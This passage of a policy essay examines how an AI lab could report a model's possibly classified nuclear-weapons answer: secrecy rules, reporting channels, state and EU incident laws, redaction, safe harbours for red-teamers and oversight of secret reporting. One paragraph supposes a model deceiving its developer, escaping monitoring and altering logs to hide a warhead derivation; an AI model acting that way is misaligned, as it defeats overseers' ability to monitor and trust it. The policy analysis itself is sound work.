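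Officials therefore follow a "no comment" policy on suspected secrets in the open literature. Training slides from EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, define a comment as any activity that could help an unauthorized person locate classified information or confirm its status or accuracy. Actions can count as comments too. If two officials flew to California the day after receiving the lab's letter, the staff would infer that the finding was accurate or classified. The slides also define open literature as information outside the federal government, which is broad enough to include the lab's logs.

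The lab can ask a narrower question by submitting the text for the department's required prepublication review. A refusal would strongly suggest that something in the text is sensitive, but it needn't identify the sensitive part or show that the design would work. If the Secretary of Energy formally classified the lab's answer, even the brief public notice that must follow would reveal that a private party had produced Restricted Data. Anyone who knew which labs had been testing their models' nuclear knowledge could then guess which lab it was.

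The lab may therefore never learn how often its model is right, which makes it hard to judge how serious the finding is or whether a fix has worked. The problem also limits what the lab can publish. If it reports nuclear results for four models and leaves them out for the fifth, readers will suspect that the fifth found something. The lab can avoid this by publishing the same wording on the same schedule for every model, whatever the test results, but readers will learn less about the harmless models too.

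### Whom to tell

The lab has several places to take the finding, and none of them handles every part of it.

| Channel | What it accepts | What protection it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's Office of Classification | Written questions, and material for review before publication | No retribution for asking about classification policy |
| State Department, for the ITAR | Voluntary disclosure of possible violations | Usually a lower penalty, but no immunity |
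| Commerce Department, for the EAR | Voluntary disclosure of possible violations | Usually a lower penalty, but no immunity |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models and test results, under voluntary agreements | Whatever confidentiality the agreement promises |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings shared among member companies | Confidentiality by contract |

For a possible nuclear secret, the lab should start with the Office of Classification. Under the regulations, anyone can write to its director, who tries to reply within 60 days. The first letter should ask how to deliver the material securely and leave out the finding itself. Officials at other agencies can get a decision faster. When they forward material, the director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance makes it secret, and 90 days to decide about new information. A lab that already tests models with government staff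 could ask them to forward its finding.

The promise of no retribution covers only questions and comments about the department's policies. It would not excuse a lab that had left a bomb design on a shared drive. Keeping quiet is also risky. Zhang and Henderson think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer if officials suspected its model of revealing nuclear information.

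The export agencies are easier to ask because the US Munitions List is public, so an official who rules that a missile part is on it usually reveals much less than one who confirms a nuclear secret. The lab can request such a ruling before it shows the answer to foreign staff. If a foreign colleague has already seen it, the lab can voluntarily disclose a possible violation. After its first notice, it normally has 60 days to give the State Department a full account, or 180 days for the Commerce Department. But the ITAR requires anyone who knows of a transfer of defence data to China or another prohibited country to tell the State Department immediately, and showing the data to a colleague who was once a Chinese citizen could count as such a transfer.

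The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with major developers. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is therefore a natural place to report a biological finding but a poor place to report one about a warhead, which should go to the cleared evaluators at the National Nuclear Security Administration. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the center's independence.

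President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates two more channels, both for computer security. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It also tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and share the results with developers "as appropriate". A lab that found a flaw in widely used software could use the clearinghouse. The order provides no equivalent for nuclear, chemical or biological findings.

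Labs can also warn one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But a contract between companies can't authorise anyone to receive Restricted Data, and many of the people reading a warning would be foreign nationals. The physicist's lab could safely tell the others to test their nuclear safeguards again, but it couldn't safely tell them what its model had written. Even the advice to retest would hint that somebody had found something.

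### Whether the finding is a reportable incident

Three states have passed laws that require AI developers to report *critical safety incidents*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar system for *serious incidents*. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for an incident | If someone is in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly report to lawmakers |
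|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours | From 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | From 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours | 24 hours | From 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | None |

The physicist's finding would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident under any of these definitions, because they depend mostly on actual harm, and an answer that one tester read in a California office has harmed nobody. The New York State Senate (2026) text lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. Another is harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines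 as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes that include expert-level help with a nuclear weapon.

The remaining kind of reportable incident does not require an injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model had worked out the warhead design during ordinary use and then altered the logs to hide it, the lab would probably have to report the deception, though it would not have to report the derivation alone.

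The state laws also exclude risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California and Illinois have the same exclusion. The exclusion would cover a model that recalled a leaked document still on the open web, even if the document remained classified, but not a successful derivation, since no source states the result. Aggregation is harder to classify because a developer could say that all the parts were public, and a regulator could reply that nobody had published the whole in a similar form. The regulator has the better argument where the parts were difficult to find or fit together.

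The EU code leads to much the same result. It gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dangerous answer in a test doesn't fall into any of these categories. However, companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the finding belongs in that report. An American lab would have to describe it without the technical content, because sending controlled information to officials in Brussels would be an export.

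American state law has a comparable reporting route. Before releasing a new model, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The physicist's finding would therefore probably reach regulators weeks or months later as a line in a routine assessment, rather than as an incident that must be reported within 72 hours.

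If the finding did become an incident, the lab should leave restricted details out of its report, because the state emergency staff who read it may have no clearance for nuclear secrets. California's reporting section, as copied on Counsel Stack, calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. A lab can supply all of that without restricted details.

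### What a lab may redact

The state laws let developers cut material from the documents they publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A lab could use that limit to argue for a vaguer description, because writing "we removed a nuclear test result for reasons of national security" would partly confirm the result.

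The lab can't give false reassurance about what it withholds. New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If the lab left out the warhead answer and wrote that its nuclear tests had raised no concerns, it would probably break that rule. It could truthfully write that it doesn't publish nuclear results for any model.

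From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted versions of everything they publish under the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer make the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid notes. But if the material contained Restricted Data, federal law would prevent the lab from showing it to an auditor without a clearance, whatever Illinois required. The lab could avoid this conflict by keeping the technical content out of its risk assessments.

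### A public summary without the content

A useful public summary would give the subject area, how serious the finding is and what the lab did about it. Any of these details can reveal too much if the lab is careless.

| Part of the summary | What the lab could publish | What would give too much away |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | "Nuclear weapons" | The component or process |
| Severity | The lab's own rating, fixed before it contacted officials | A rating that changed after officials replied |
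| Remedy | "We blocked the subject and retested the model on harmless questions" | Examples of the questions that the model now refuses |

The severity rating is the detail most likely to cause trouble. If the lab first rated the answer as moderate and raised it to severe after meeting with officials in Washington, readers would learn what the officials thought. The lab can avoid this by settling the rating before the meeting, but the published rating may then be wrong, and the lab couldn't correct it without creating the same problem.

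The summary should also leave out how the model reached the answer. Confirming that public sources are enough to work it out is itself a hazard, and few people other than regulators need that detail.

The Law Reform Institute came close to this format when it reported its export-control test in Just Security, giving the overall result and its limits but withholding the categories. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less in their December 2026 statement on cryptography, withholding even the exact dates of discovery.

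### Thresholds and safe harbours

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrecy, and to tell developers how to test models against them. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large labs, but that smaller developers need an open process. They would prioritize open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo, and AI systems that can do scientific research and might reconstruct secrets using tools.

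A precise threshold could itself be secret, since a rule such as "report any answer that gives this quantity correctly" would have to state the quantity. The government could instead publish thresholds for behaviour, such as any design more detailed than the general descriptions it already treats as unclassified, and keep the technical version for cleared evaluators. These thresholds would catch many harmless answers, but the physicist would at least know when to make a report. They would also help small developers more than the other proposals would, because small developers are the least likely to know whom to call.

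A *safe harbour* protects people who follow agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. This would help an outside tester whose questions about warheads looked like an attack, but it would not bind the Energy Department or a prosecutor. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for export licences would bind the government, but it covers transfers to foreign testers and would not change the Atomic Energy Act.

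LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation if they report a danger or help a government investigation. The physicist would have some protection as an employee responsible for assessing serious risks, but a contractor who saw the same answer could lose the contract for reporting it.

A safe harbour for this case would therefore need to come from the federal government and cover both nuclear and export law. It could protect testers who stopped promptly, secured the material and reported it within a few days. It should not protect a lab that released the model anyway, or one that used "testing" as an excuse to collect weapon designs. Congress would probably have to create it, since a department can't waive statutory criminal penalties through guidance. Of the proposals, this one would do the most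 to remove labs' incentive to avoid testing.

### Who checks the people keeping the secret

Secret reporting lets labs and agencies avoid scrutiny. A lab could call an embarrassing failure a national security matter, and an agency could hide that it had ignored a warning. Part 1045 forbids officials from classifying nuclear information to conceal errors, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders can't easily tell when officials break that rule.

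Critics have good reason to be concerned about the present arrangements. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. In California, even the legislators who receive the reports may get versions with alleged trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reports. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies got a preview, but open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan's (2026) *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, so the firms that knew the rules were mostly large ones. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents,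 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The confirmation problem justifies very little of this secrecy. It is a reason to hide what a model wrote and whether it was right, but a much weaker reason to hide the reporting procedure, the number of reports an agency receives in a year across all subjects, or how long the agency takes to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Yearly totals would be modest evidence, but they would show whether anyone was using the system.

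Someone outside the lab and the agency also needs to see the secret part. The Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a company followed the law, and most won't be able to read a nuclear finding. Cleared congressional staff, an agency's inspector general, or a small standing panel like the one in the NSA's 1981 review scheme could read it. Such a panel could publish how often it disagreed with the agency without identifying any finding.
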